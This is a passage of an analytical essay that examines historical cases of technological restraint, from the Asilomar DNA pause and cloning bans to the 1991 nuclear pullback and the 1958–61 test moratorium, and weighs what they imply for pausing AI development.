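Korzekwa (2023) summarises the three studies in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* and concludes that social attitudes strongly determine whether people pursue a technology. This is plausible, and he warns that some of his lessons are speculative, but the argument has the same flaw as the labour repression argument. All three technologies met strong disapproval and made slow progress, but AI Impacts had picked them because of the slow progress. A test would need technologies that people condemned but pursued anyway. In vitro fertilisation, which met fierce ethical objections in the 1970s, would be a good place to start.

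Korzekwa says the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation is that it isn't clear who was tempted. The world might gain trillions of dollars a year from geoengineering, but Heninger puts the net gain to a large country at around $10 billion. Pfizer might not have earned much more by finishing its COVID-19 vaccine two months sooner. Restraint is easier when most of the benefit would go to other people. Korzekwa expects AI developers to capture the value of their work more easily than reactor builders or geoengineering users would, so these cases probably make restraint look easier than it would be for an AI company.

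### Useless, expensive or resisted?

A sceptic can object that many of these technologies were of little value to the people who gave them up. An air force's decision to cancel a bad aeroplane is not evidence that it would give up a good one. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* concedes a similar point, that a pause is a less interesting analogy for AI policy if progress had become harder for technical reasons.

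The objection removes much of Maas's list. Electric cars had an equal share of the American market in the 1900s, and Maas attributes their decline partly to buyers who came to see petrol cars as more masculine. But the batteries of the time stored very little energy, which explains most of the decline without any restraint. Nuclear-powered aircraft were abandoned because of cost as well as worries about risk, and long-range missiles were about to take over much of their purpose. French hovertrains failed because of conflicts of interest among the country's elite. Maas concedes that some actors gave up a technology because they thought it unworkable, too costly or redundant, and that genuine concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public pressure drove the decision in only "a few cases".

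If the objection ruled out nine in ten candidates, 16 of the 160 would remain. Those would be plenty to show that restraint happens, but we couldn't use them to estimate how often.

AI Impacts' cases are stronger. Challenge trials clearly work, because researchers keep using them. France built reactors while Italy banned them, so Italy was rejecting a technology that worked. The essay *Let go of the nuclear retrofuture* argues that nuclear power faded because reactors never got much cheaper, while solar panels and batteries improved enormously after 1980. That is a good reason not to expect many new reactors today, but it doesn't explain why Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, when solar power was still far too expensive to replace it.

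The expense may be partly a result of restraint. Korzekwa reports that reactors became cheaper with experience, as most technologies do, until about 1970. After that, regulation and public opposition raised the cost of each plant and reduced the number built, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. Similarly, opponents of geoengineering object that nobody has shown it to be safe, but this is because opponents stopped the experiments. So a historian who finds that an abandoned technology was expensive or unproven still has to check whether this was already true when people turned against it.

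Even then, it is hard to say how much caution contributed to the restraint. In a comment on the essay *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a reader objected to scoring protests by subtracting from 100 per cent the probability that the restraint would have happened without them. That method assumes the protests made restraint certain, when they might have raised its probability only from, say, 60 to 70 per cent. The proper comparison is between the probability with the protests and the probability without them, but history happened only once, so neither can be measured directly. A rough check is still possible. If a nuclear aircraft already had a 90 per cent chance of cancellation on cost alone, fear of a crash can't have added more than ten percentage points.

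### Verdicts that come too early

Sometimes a list includes the right cases but misclassifies one as a success or a failure. Secret cheating causes the worst of these errors. The Soviet Union hid much of its germ weapons work behind an organisation called Biopreparat, so for years a failure of restraint looked like a success. Korzekwa says Soviet germ weapons are the best example he can think of where a government secretly did something widely regarded as unethical.

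A hidden failure distorts a list more than ordinary citation bias does, because writers cite it as readily as a real success. If five of the 30 failures in the earlier example of 40 attempts are secret, writers who favour restraint, citing 80 per cent of apparent successes and 20 per cent of known failures, will list 12 successes and five failures. The apparent success rate rises from 57 to 71 per cent, and four of the 12 successes are false, though readers can't tell which from the list. Defectors and archives eventually expose some secret programmes, so older successes are better tested than recent ones.

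Observers can also mistake a success for a failure. Iraq got rid of its chemical and biological weapons in the 1990s, and in 2003 the United States and Britain invaded, believing it still had them.

Cases that are still running cause a similar problem, even when no one lies. Geddes's example is the economist Albert Hirschman's study of inflation in Chile up to 1961. Inflation had fallen from 33 per cent in 1959 to 5 per cent in 1960 and 10 per cent in 1961, and Hirschman suggested that rival groups would learn that the contest driving up prices was futile. Inflation soon returned to its old levels. Collier and Mahoney defend Hirschman, who also allowed that perhaps "nothing is resolved". They add that a badly timed end date is an ordinary risk of error and not selection bias, because it doesn't mislead in a consistent direction.

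They are right about inflation, which can go up or down after the data stop. But a renunciation can only go from holding to broken, so ending the data early always makes restraint look more successful. If every renunciation had a 5 per cent chance of breaking each year, 77 per cent would still stand after five years, but only 21 per cent after 30. A list of mostly recent cases would show a high success rate even though most of them would eventually fail. A list drawn up in 2010 would have counted the INF Treaty, which later collapsed, as a lasting success.

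In 2023 AI Impacts dated all three of its investigated cases "to present", but two of them have changed since. In June 2025 the World Bank dropped its ban on funding nuclear energy (Slashdot, *World Bank Lifts Ban on Funding Nuclear Energy in Boost to Industry*). On geoengineering, Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024) counted only a handful of small outdoor experiments of any kind and reported that the idea was still contentious. McBride's *Bipartisan Backlash Against Geoengineering and Carbon Removal in the United States* (2025) described opposition from both American parties. Restraint on geoengineering may be getting stronger, but it is too soon to count it as having held or failed.

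### What one success can prove

One real case of restraint is enough to refute the claim that restraint is impossible, even if the case comes from a badly biased list. If restraint were impossible, there would be no successes to select. The values of s and f affect how often successes appear on a list, but not whether a particular success happened. AI Impacts uses geoengineering as such a case, arguing that human-level AI could also be feasible yet remain uncreated.

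Miscoding threatens this defence more than selection does. A single case refutes the claim that restraint is impossible only if the technology worked, the actor could have had it, and the actor really stopped. Geoengineering is a fairly weak example because nobody has established that it would work as hoped. The American renunciation of germ weapons is much better because it meets all three conditions. A writer who only needs to show that restraint can happen would do better to check one case thoroughly than to list ten.

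True successes can also refute claims about what restraint requires. Collier and Mahoney defend studying cases that all share an outcome partly because such cases can eliminate explanations. Nixon renounced germ weapons more than two years before any country signed the Biological Weapons Convention, so a state can stop without a treaty. Anyone who claims that restraint on AI requires a treaty needs a reason why AI is different.

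A list of successes can't show that the conditions its cases share made them succeed, because the failures may have had the same conditions. A government deciding whether to stop first would also want to know the odds of success, but the list doesn't show them, since ten genuine successes could have come from 12 attempts or from a thousand.

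## The usual success stories, examined case by case

Most of the successes that writers on AI cite come from biology. They include the gene-splicing pause of the 1970s, the bans on human cloning and gene-edited babies, and the American pause in funding for experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. In each case, people who could have done the work held back. But some of them gave up very little, and none was trying to convince a hostile government of anything. The best example of restraint that a military rival reciprocated is the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991 and 1992, which are not among the cases counted above.

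### Gene splicing and the Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University and others worried that dangerous bacteria might acquire resistance to antibiotics, or that harmless ones might acquire cancer-causing genes. In July 1974 they published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments until someone had assessed the risks. Berg later recalled that everyone complied.

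The pause in recombinant DNA research was narrow and short. In February 1975 about 150 people, nearly all of them life scientists, met at the Asilomar conference in California. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead with precautions matched to the risk, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued rules for the scientists it funded, based mainly on the Asilomar recommendations.

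Biologists expected a great deal from gene splicing, so their pause is more impressive than giving up something useless would have been. But the pause only delayed their work, and by 1982 an American drug company was selling human insulin made by bacteria with spliced genes. Asilomar is a good precedent for a moratorium that ended roughly as its proposers intended, but a poor one for giving up a technology.

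People also remember Asilomar as a case of scientists governing themselves, but *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, concludes that their self-policing was a small part of a much larger process. On the evening that the NIH announced its rules, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard and MIT are based, held a public hearing on the research. A local review board then met twice a week through the autumn, under threat of a complete ban if it could not agree on rules that the city council would accept. The resulting ordinance of February 1977 went further than the NIH rules by requiring regular laboratory inspections. The essay seems right about the rules, but it understates the importance of the moratorium, which the biologists began before any law required it.

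The NIH rules did not restrain everyone. In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco cloned a rat's insulin gene using a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria) that the NIH had not yet certified. The rules also never bound companies that took no NIH money. The NIH began loosening them in 1978, as the accidents people had feared did not happen, and a much milder version still applies to the institutions it funds.

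Biologists had a way of catching each other that AI companies lack. Biologists work largely for credit, which they claim by publishing their experiments. Anyone who broke the moratorium would have had to either reveal the violation by publishing or keep the result secret and gain little from it. An AI company can train a model in private and sell access to it without revealing how it trained the model.

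### Cloned and edited children

Of the biological cases, the restraint on human cloning has held best. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Within weeks President Bill Clinton barred federal funding for cloning a human being and asked private laboratories to hold off as well. Dozens of countries later banned human cloning. The United Nations General Assembly called for a worldwide ban in a nonbinding 2005 declaration, but the United States never passed a federal law against the practice. A company linked to the Raëlian religious movement claimed in 2002 to have produced a cloned baby but offered no proof, and nearly 30 years after Dolly, nobody has shown that a cloned child exists.

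Refraining from human cloning required little sacrifice. Dolly was the only lamb to come from 277 cloned embryos, so early attempts with humans would probably have caused many miscarriages and sick babies. Hardly anyone wanted a cloned child enough to accept those risks, and a country with cloned citizens would have no advantage over its neighbours. Scientists also continued with the more useful applications, cloning farm animals and making cloned human embryos for stem cell research. The technical obstacles have since shrunk. Chinese researchers announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys, so difficulty alone is now a weaker explanation for the restraint.

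Heritable genome editing is more tempting, because it might one day protect a family's descendants from a disease, although most families at risk can already avoid passing on a disease by testing embryos. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to use the technique to create a child before researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui went ahead anyway, with twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born in 2019. That December a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. It also convicted two of his collaborators.

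China's punishment of He Jiankui came too late to protect the three children born from embryos he had edited, but it may have deterred others. China made implanting edited or cloned embryos a crime in 2021, and no one else has reported the birth of a gene-edited child.

The restraint on heritable editing looks less secure than it did a few years ago. In the United States it depends partly on a federal budget clause that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials, and Congress has to keep renewing that clause. In 2025 American start-ups began raising money to research heritable editing, including Preventive, which raised about $30 million. The same year, several gene therapy associations called for a ten-year international moratorium, which suggests they did not trust the existing restraint to last.

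### The pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research is the weakest of the biological successes. In 2011 two teams, one Dutch and one American, reported that they had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to pause such work for 60 days, and the pause lasted about a year. In October 2014, after safety lapses at government laboratories, the US government suspended new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. It asked researchers who already had funding, or who had private backers, to stop voluntarily.

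Virologists disagreed about how much they were giving up by pausing the experiments. Supporters said the experiments helped identify the next pandemic and prepare vaccines for it, while critics thought the benefits were small and the danger of an escape was large. The pause at least forced the government to commission a formal study of the risks and benefits.

Much of the work continued through exemptions and narrow definitions. The NIH applied the pause to about 20 projects, then let roughly half resume. In 2016 it decided that bat coronavirus experiments by EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit, and the Wuhan Institute of Virology fell outside the pause. Critics have disputed that decision since the COVID-19 pandemic. Laboratories abroad could ignore the pause.

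The US government lifted its pause on gain-of-function research in December 2017 and began reviewing the riskiest proposals individually, though only a handful reached the reviewers. When the pause letter cited this research in 2023, the American pause had been over for more than five years. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other "countries of concern", and a suspension elsewhere until officials had written a new policy.

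### Who was watching

The cloning bans and the other biological cases can't show whether Beijing would believe that an American AI pause was real, because none of them was addressed to a military rival. Berg was writing to other biologists, and the NIH was deciding what to fund. Berg's moratorium is somewhat better evidence about competing AI companies, since his colleagues were also competing to make discoveries first and many of them stopped at the same time.

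Soviet scientists attended Asilomar, where the organisers kept germ weapons off the agenda. Moscow was by then setting up a secret programme to use gene splicing in such weapons. Berg's moratorium was not aimed at that programme, so its failure to slow the programme is not evidence against moratoria among scientists. But Asilomar is a poor precedent for restraint between great powers, because the Soviet Union was preparing to use the technology for weapons.

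An earlier effort by scientists did catch the attention of a foreign power, and it backfired. In 1939, Szilárd began a campaign for secrecy about nuclear fission that persuaded some journals to hold papers back. According to *Issues in Science and Technology*, Igor Kurchatov and other Soviet physicists noticed that the American journal *Physical Review* was publishing fewer papers on the subject. They concluded that nuclear weapons were a real possibility and pressed Moscow harder to take them seriously. They had interpreted the drop correctly, since the Americans were continuing the research without publishing it. If an AI company stopped publishing, a rival might well assume that it had found something.

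### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

Tactical nuclear weapons are shorter-range weapons meant for use on or near a battlefield, such as artillery shells and torpedoes. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would withdraw most of its tactical nuclear weapons and destroy many of them. He would do so whatever the Soviet Union did, but he invited Mikhail Gorbachev to "go down this road with us". Gorbachev responded with his own pledges on 5 October. In January 1992, after Bush had announced a second round of cuts, Boris Yeltsin, president of the new Russian state, took over the Soviet pledges and added to them.

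The U.S. State Department (2020) lists the pledges on tactical weapons in its annual report on compliance with arms control:

| Weapons | Bush, September 1991 | Gorbachev, October 1991 | Yeltsin, January 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells and short-range ground missiles | Destroy all warheads | Destroy all warheads | End production and destroy the stockpile |
| Nuclear mines | No separate pledge | Destroy all | End production and destroy the stockpile |
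| Weapons on ships and submarines | Bring ashore, destroy many, store the rest | Bring ashore, destroy some, store the rest | Destroy a third |
| Air-defence missiles | No pledge | Store centrally, destroy some | Destroy half |
| Air-launched weapons | Withdraw those of land-based naval aircraft | Store those of land-based naval aircraft | Destroy half |

Bush kept nuclear bombs for American aircraft in Europe, and both sides kept the long-range missiles on their submarines. Even so, the cuts were deep and very fast. By May 1992 Russia had collected the tactical warheads from all the other former Soviet republics, and in July Bush announced that the American withdrawal was complete. The cuts were fast partly because presidents could make them without asking a legislature, as *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* (Sokov and Potter, 2018) points out.

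The 1991 nuclear pullback is much better evidence of reciprocation than anything from biology. The United States acted first and the Soviet Union matched it, which Moscow had failed to do after Nixon renounced germ weapons. The pullback is weaker evidence that restraint can win over a suspicious rival, because Gorbachev needed little persuading. Bush telephoned him before the speech announcing the cuts to warn him, as History News Network's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016) recounts. Bush was also taking up proposals that Gorbachev had made years earlier, according to the National Security Archive (2016), which publishes declassified documents. Bush could therefore equally be described as the one who reciprocated.

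The weapons had also lost much of their value to the United States. With Germany reunited and the Warsaw Pact gone, nuclear shells in western Germany could have hit mostly Germans or their newly friendly neighbours. The Los Angeles Times news analysis *Bush Acted to Help Gorbachev Control A-Arms* reported at the time that American experts had discussed many of the measures for years. Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, had argued since the mid-1980s for banning nuclear cruise missiles aboard ships.

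The failed coup against Gorbachev in August 1991 made American officials worry about who controlled Soviet nuclear weapons. Bush wanted those warheads somewhere safe, and Gorbachev had good reasons to want the same. This precedent might encourage an AI developer whose rival is already frightened of its own systems, but it offers much less to a developer whose rival thinks it is about to win.

American intelligence was sceptical of Gorbachev's reply, though it doubted his ability to carry it out more than his sincerity. The Black Vault's *Gorbachev’s Response to the US Nuclear Initiative* reproduces a CIA assessment of his accompanying promise to take 503 long-range missiles off alert. The CIA noted that his figures included some missiles that the Soviet Union had already deactivated, so part of the promise changed nothing. In November 1991, a month before the Soviet Union dissolved, the agency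 estimated that his tactical pledges, if carried out, would destroy almost 75 per cent of the Soviet stock. It doubted that he could manage this and expected him to ask for American help, according to the Center for History and New Media.

### Did Russia keep its word?

The initiatives included no inspections or other agreed way for either side to check the other's compliance, and the only texts were presidential speeches. The U.S. State Department concedes that the two governments never precisely defined which weapons the pledges covered, or what counted as eliminating a warhead or moving it to central storage.

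In February 2018 the Russian foreign ministry said that Russia had cut its tactical weapons by 75 per cent and moved the rest to central storage within its territory. This is almost exactly what the CIA had expected the pledges to achieve. The ministry's figure may be a true count, or it may be the target reported as if it had been met.

The clearest breach was of Russia's pledge to remove all nuclear warheads from its ground forces. According to the State Department, Vladimir Putin, then secretary of Russia's Security Council, reportedly said in April 1999 that Yeltsin had signed a decree on developing and using tactical nuclear weapons. Russian newspapers reported that the council had approved a nuclear role for a new ground-launched missile, the Iskander. In 2005 a Russian general told American officials that he could not say Russia would keep all its pledges. The department concluded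 that Russia no longer considered itself bound by the pledge on ground forces.

Yeltsin had helped undo his own promise. He probably meant it in 1992, when Russia was poor and on good terms with the West. By April 1999, its army had decayed and NATO was bombing Yugoslavia over Russian objections. A sincere pledge can still fail when the reasons for it disappear. Nothing in the initiatives required Russia to disclose a change of policy.

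American officials have also overstated the breach. DiNanno (2026), in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that Russia had failed to remove or destroy its shorter-range nuclear systems and had "modernized and expanded" them. Russia did modernise them, but his department had acknowledged in 2020 that Russia had moved its warheads into fewer storage sites. In 2026 the department saw no sign of a large-scale increase in the number of warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons*.

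The best public estimates suggest that the tactical stock has fallen by at least about 85 per cent since 1991. Estimates of the Soviet stock that year ran from about 12,000 warheads to nearly 22,000, while Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, put the Russian figure at about 1,794. They have little confidence in the exact number and warn that public figures come mainly from the American military, which tends to favour worst-case estimates. The pledges don't explain the whole reduction, since Russia would have had to retire many ageing warheads anyway.

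Without inspections, even well-informed outsiders struggle to tell whether a reported breach is real. In 2010 American officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that Russia had moved tactical warheads close to NATO countries. Lewis (2010) complained in *Russian Tactical Nuclear Weapons* that the newspaper had used the same words for warheads, missiles, missiles armed with warheads, and the units that handle them. His best guess was that Russia had begun deploying Iskander missiles with conventional warheads.

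As of 2026, most of the weapons withdrawn in the early 1990s are still gone, but both sides are moving away from the arrangement. Kristensen and colleagues report that a nuclear storage site in Belarus is nearly finished. If Russia keeps warheads there, it can no longer say that all its warheads are on its own territory. Potapkins (2026) reports in *Could Nuclear Warheads Really Be Deployed to the Baltic States?* that Latvia and Lithuania have been considering whether to host NATO nuclear weapons temporarily in a war or similar crisis. The United States is developing a new nuclear cruise missile for its attack submarines, a type of weapon that Bush ordered ashore.

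The dispute has also damaged later arms control. New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving American and Russian nuclear forces without any legally binding limits (Woolf, 2026, *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*). Putin had offered to observe the treaty's main limits for another year, but the United States refused. DiNanno called the treaty's failure to cover tactical weapons its fundamental flaw, cited Russia's record on the 1991 pledges, and announced "the end of U.S. unilateral restraint".

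## Restraint reversed: the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The moratorium on nuclear testing that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began in 1958 ended abruptly, whereas Russia drifted away from its 1991 pledges over many years. Moscow announced on 30 August 1961 that it would test again, and did so on 1 September. This is a less clear case of Soviet cheating than opponents of restraint could claim, because of what each side had promised.

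### The promises

On 31 March 1958 the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, decreed an end to all Soviet nuclear tests and called on the United States and Britain to follow. The decree left the Soviet Union free to test again if they carried on testing. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, cited this clause in an August interview with Pravda. The Soviet diplomat Arkadev (1958) circulated the interview at the United Nations in *Letter dated 6 September 1958 from the Acting Permanent Representative*.

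The Soviet Union gave up little by halting its tests, because it had just finished an unusually intense series, while the United States had announced a series but not yet begun it. President Dwight Eisenhower (1958), in *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, complained that the Soviet Union had promised "in bold headlines" to stop and had added "in small type" that it might not. His government called the halt a propaganda manoeuvre, according to a news report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past. The suspicion was reasonable, since a government that intended to resume testing could have made the same announcement then and lost nothing.

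The Americans went ahead with their test series, setting off about fifty explosions between the end of March and the end of October by the Soviet count. Khrushchev accused them of using his halt to gain a military advantage. They may have gained one, but they had planned the tests before he stopped testing, so they were carrying on as before more than exploiting his restraint.

Washington became more willing to stop after a conference of experts from both blocs met in Geneva that summer. The experts concluded that 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents. On 22 August, the day after the experts finished, Eisenhower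 offered in his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958) to stop American testing for one year from the start of treaty negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. The United States might then extend the halt year by year if an inspection system was working and wider arms control was making progress.

Khrushchev called a one-year halt meaningless because preparing the next series of tests took exactly a year. The White House had worried about giving the same impression. In *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, an aide named Goodpaster recorded a warning that a nine-month halt would make the United States look as if it were only waiting for its next series.

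The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1958. In *Letter dated 31 October 1958 from the Permanent Representative*, its ambassador to the United Nations, Sobolev (1958), conveyed its claim to a right to match, one for one, every American and British test since March. The United States and Britain stopped testing when the negotiations opened on 31 October, but the Soviet Union set off two more bombs in early November. Eisenhower declared in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) that these tests relieved the United States of any obligation under his offer to suspend testing. He continued the American halt anyway, so the moratorium survived its first week, and the Soviet tests ceased.

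The Soviet Union made its clearest promise in August 1959, as the New Zealand newspaper the Press reported in *Atom Tests* (1959). On 29 December, with no treaty in sight, Eisenhower announced in his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) that the American moratorium would expire in two days. The United States would then be free to test, but would give notice before doing so.

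| Date | Government | Promise | When the promise would lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 1958 | Soviet Union | No tests | If other nuclear powers kept testing |
| 22 August 1958 | United States | No tests for a year from the start of talks | If the Soviet Union resumed |
| 7 November 1958 | United States | No tests "for the time being" | When Washington chose |
| 28 August 1959 | Soviet Union | No tests | If "the Western Powers" resumed |
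| 29 December 1959 | United States | Notice before any test | No date given |

### The resumption

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did not test in 1960, but France exploded its first bomb in the Sahara that February and three more by the end of April 1961. In a 1961 statement to the United Nations, Czechoslovakia, a Soviet ally, complained that the Americans and British had negotiated in Geneva while doing nothing to stop their ally France from testing.

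American intelligence learned of the Soviet announcement of 30 August 1961 before Moscow broadcast it, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The White House released its reply about two hours after the broadcast.

According to the website Nuclear Weapon Archive, the Soviet Union set off 59 nuclear explosions in 1961, all on or after 1 September, and 79 more in 1962. Its busiest year before the moratorium had been 1958, with 34. The largest of the 1961 tests, on 30 October, had a yield of 50 megatons, more than 3,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, and remains the largest nuclear explosion by any country. Based on the figures in Atomic Archive's *Soviet Union's Nuclear Tests*, the tests from 1961 to 1965 account for more than three-quarters of the explosive power of all Soviet tests.

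President John F. Kennedy was confident on 31 August that the American stockpile was "wholly adequate" for the country's defence, according to the White House (1961). Five days later he ordered new underground tests (*Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*, 1961). The first took place in Nevada on 15 September, and American atmospheric tests followed in April 1962.

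If the stockpile was adequate, military need can't fully explain why the United States resumed testing so quickly. Politics mattered more than military need in Britain too. Moore, in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, found in the archives that British ministers were very reluctant to resume testing and that neither the armed forces nor the atomic scientists lobbied hard for it. Britain tested mainly to support the United States.

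### Why it broke down

The three governments never agreed on how to verify a test ban. An underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet negotiators at first demanded what amounted to a veto over inspections. They later dropped it, but by then the Americans had new data suggesting that the Geneva experts had been too optimistic about telling tests from earthquakes. Burr and Montford note that the new data turned out to be wrong.

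Even so, the two sides came fairly close to a deal. By the spring of 1960 they had agreed on the outline of a treaty that would ban all but small underground tests, with a moratorium on those. They hoped to settle the length of that moratorium and the number of inspections at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, which ended any chance of agreement at the summit.

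Khrushchev may have disliked inspectors because they would expose Soviet weakness, rather than because he was planning secret tests. He wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". A rival has trouble telling whether a state is refusing verification because it is weak or because it is cheating.

Both governments were also under pressure at home. The Pentagon constantly pressed for new tests, as did scientists such as Edward Teller, and Soviet generals pressed Khrushchev. The State Department's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961) reproduces an American intelligence estimate made a week after the resumption. The analysts judged that the Soviet Union's technical reasons for testing had grown over time, and that the most urgent was probably the development of defences against missiles. A moratorium does not reduce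 this kind of pressure, because weapons designers keep producing ideas they cannot test.

The analysts thought the Berlin crisis determined the timing of the tests. Khrushchev wanted Western concessions over West Berlin, and the Western powers responded with military preparations. That summer he displayed Soviet air power, suspended troop cuts and increased the defence budget. When the West still made no concessions, he chose nuclear tests as a more forceful show of strength, probably in late July. The analysts inferred this without access to Soviet records, but Khrushchev also tied the tests to Berlin. Realtime 1960s' *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests* recounts that on 9 September he insisted he had resumed testing only because the West was threatening war over his proposed German peace treaty. The White House had already called this a pretext because, in its view, Moscow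 had created the crisis.

The Soviet Union could test within weeks of deciding because its crews had been preparing the test sites for many months. The American analysts described these preparations as "contingent", so they did not think Moscow had planned all along to resume testing. They also believed that Soviet leaders had expected in the spring that the United States would test first and take the blame. By July or August this no longer seemed likely, and Moscow had to decide whether to test first itself.

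### Whether the Soviet Union cheated

There is no good evidence that the Soviet Union tested in secret during the moratorium. The intelligence estimate mentions secret testing only as a hypothetical, and the later Soviet record lists no tests in 1959 or 1960.

The charge that Moscow broke its word is much stronger. Eisenhower's statement of December 1959 ended the American commitment, apart from the promise to give notice, but the Soviet commitment would lapse only if the Western powers resumed testing. Neither the United States nor Britain had done so by September 1961.

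The Soviet Union's best defence for resuming tests is that France, a Western power, had already tested four times. But France had never tested before 1960, so its tests were not a resumption. The Soviet Union also kept to its moratorium for 18 months after the first French explosion, which suggests that it did not regard the pledge as void.

The Soviet Union therefore broke a public promise but not an agreement, since none existed. It did announce the change, but only two days ahead. The United States had refused to be bound for the previous 20 months, and a Soviet planner who had read Eisenhower's statement could reasonably have prepared for an American resumption. Listing the episode simply as Soviet cheating also leaves out the almost 34 months in which two hostile superpowers, with no inspectors, refrained from testing weapons that both badly wanted to improve.

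### Small experiments at Los Alamos

The United States also kept some of its weapons experiments secret. In 1959 scientists at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, began to doubt that some bombs already in service would be safe in an accident. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987) describes how they proposed underground experiments that would release almost no nuclear energy. Eisenhower approved them after his atomic energy chief assured him that none would release more energy than a pound of high explosive. The laboratory received word on 31 December 1959 that such an experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test".

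Los Alamos carried out 35 of these experiments, beginning in January 1960, and stopped when the Soviet Union resumed full testing. The Livermore laboratory did a smaller number in Nevada. The largest at Los Alamos released as much energy as 0.4 pounds of high explosive, while the Hiroshima bomb released tens of millions of times more.

The Los Alamos experiments did not break an American promise, because all of them took place after the formal moratorium had expired, and Eisenhower had said publicly that laboratory experiments would continue. According to Thorn and Westervelt, the experiments could contribute essentially nothing to the design of the most advanced new weapons.

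But officials kept the experiments secret, with an announcement ready in case they needed one. Few outsiders knew of them until Eisenhower's former science adviser published a memoir in 1976. If Soviet intelligence had found out, the Soviet Union could have accused the United States of secret testing. The United States would then have had to defend a definition of "test" that no other country had agreed to.

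The accepted definition of a nuclear test has since become stricter. In the late 1970s American officials decided that a future test ban should allow experiments like those at Los Alamos, up to the energy of 100 pounds of explosive. The main nuclear powers now understand the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 to forbid any explosion that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). A few of the Los Alamos experiments produced such a reaction, so they would be violations today. A pause in AI training would raise the same problem of definition if a developer stopped its largest training runs but continued with small experiments.

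Thorn and Westervelt conclude that a country that depends on nuclear weapons can get into serious trouble during a moratorium. Their employer, Los Alamos, had an obvious interest in testing, but the safety problem was real. One of the weapon designs suspected of being unsafe could be made safe only because the laboratory happened to have tested a safer version before the halt. Much of the laboratory's testing expertise had also moved to other work in less than a year. The moratorium had real drawbacks for the United States, which makes it more impressive that Eisenhower and Kennedy kept to it after their obligation had ended.

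### From the moratorium to the 1963 treaty

The Soviet resumption made American leaders wary of informal promises. In *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*, on 26 January 1963, Kennedy (1963) postponed underground tests while the latest talks continued, but said that the United States had "no intention of again accepting an indefinite moratorium". He was still willing to pause testing temporarily if the pause had a purpose and he could end it at any time.

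Inspections continued to divide the negotiators. The Americans had once wanted 20 a year but by early 1963 were asking for eight to ten. Kennedy was prepared to consider five or six, but Khrushchev would not go above three. They finally avoided the problem by leaving out underground tests, the hardest to detect from abroad. In June 1963 Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech that Khrushchev praised, and on 5 August the three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) describes it as the first significant arms control treaty between the Cold War blocs.

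The moratorium deserves some credit for the treaty. The Geneva talks began at the same time as the halt, and the United States first suggested a ban limited to those three environments in 1959, while the halt was in force. By 1963 the negotiators knew exactly which dispute they could not resolve. But the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both sides, and each also feared that more countries would get the bomb, with Washington worried about China and Moscow about West Germany, so it is hard to say whether the treaty would have come without the moratorium.

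The memory of 1961 also affected the terms on which the United States accepted the treaty. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officers, could have led the Senate to reject it by opposing it. They supported it on the condition that the government adopt four safeguards: a vigorous programme of underground tests, strong weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests quickly, and better detection of foreign ones. Kennedy's government had complained in 1961 that the Soviet Union resumed testing "after a great deal of preparation". Two years later it agreed to make its own preparations while intending to keep the treaty, so readiness to resume testing is poor evidence that restraint is insincere.

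The treaty ended atmospheric testing by the superpowers and the fallout from it, though France and China tested in the atmosphere for years afterward. It did not slow the arms race much, because underground testing became routine. A writer who counts the treaty as a success has to say whether its aim was to protect public health or to stop the development of new weapons.

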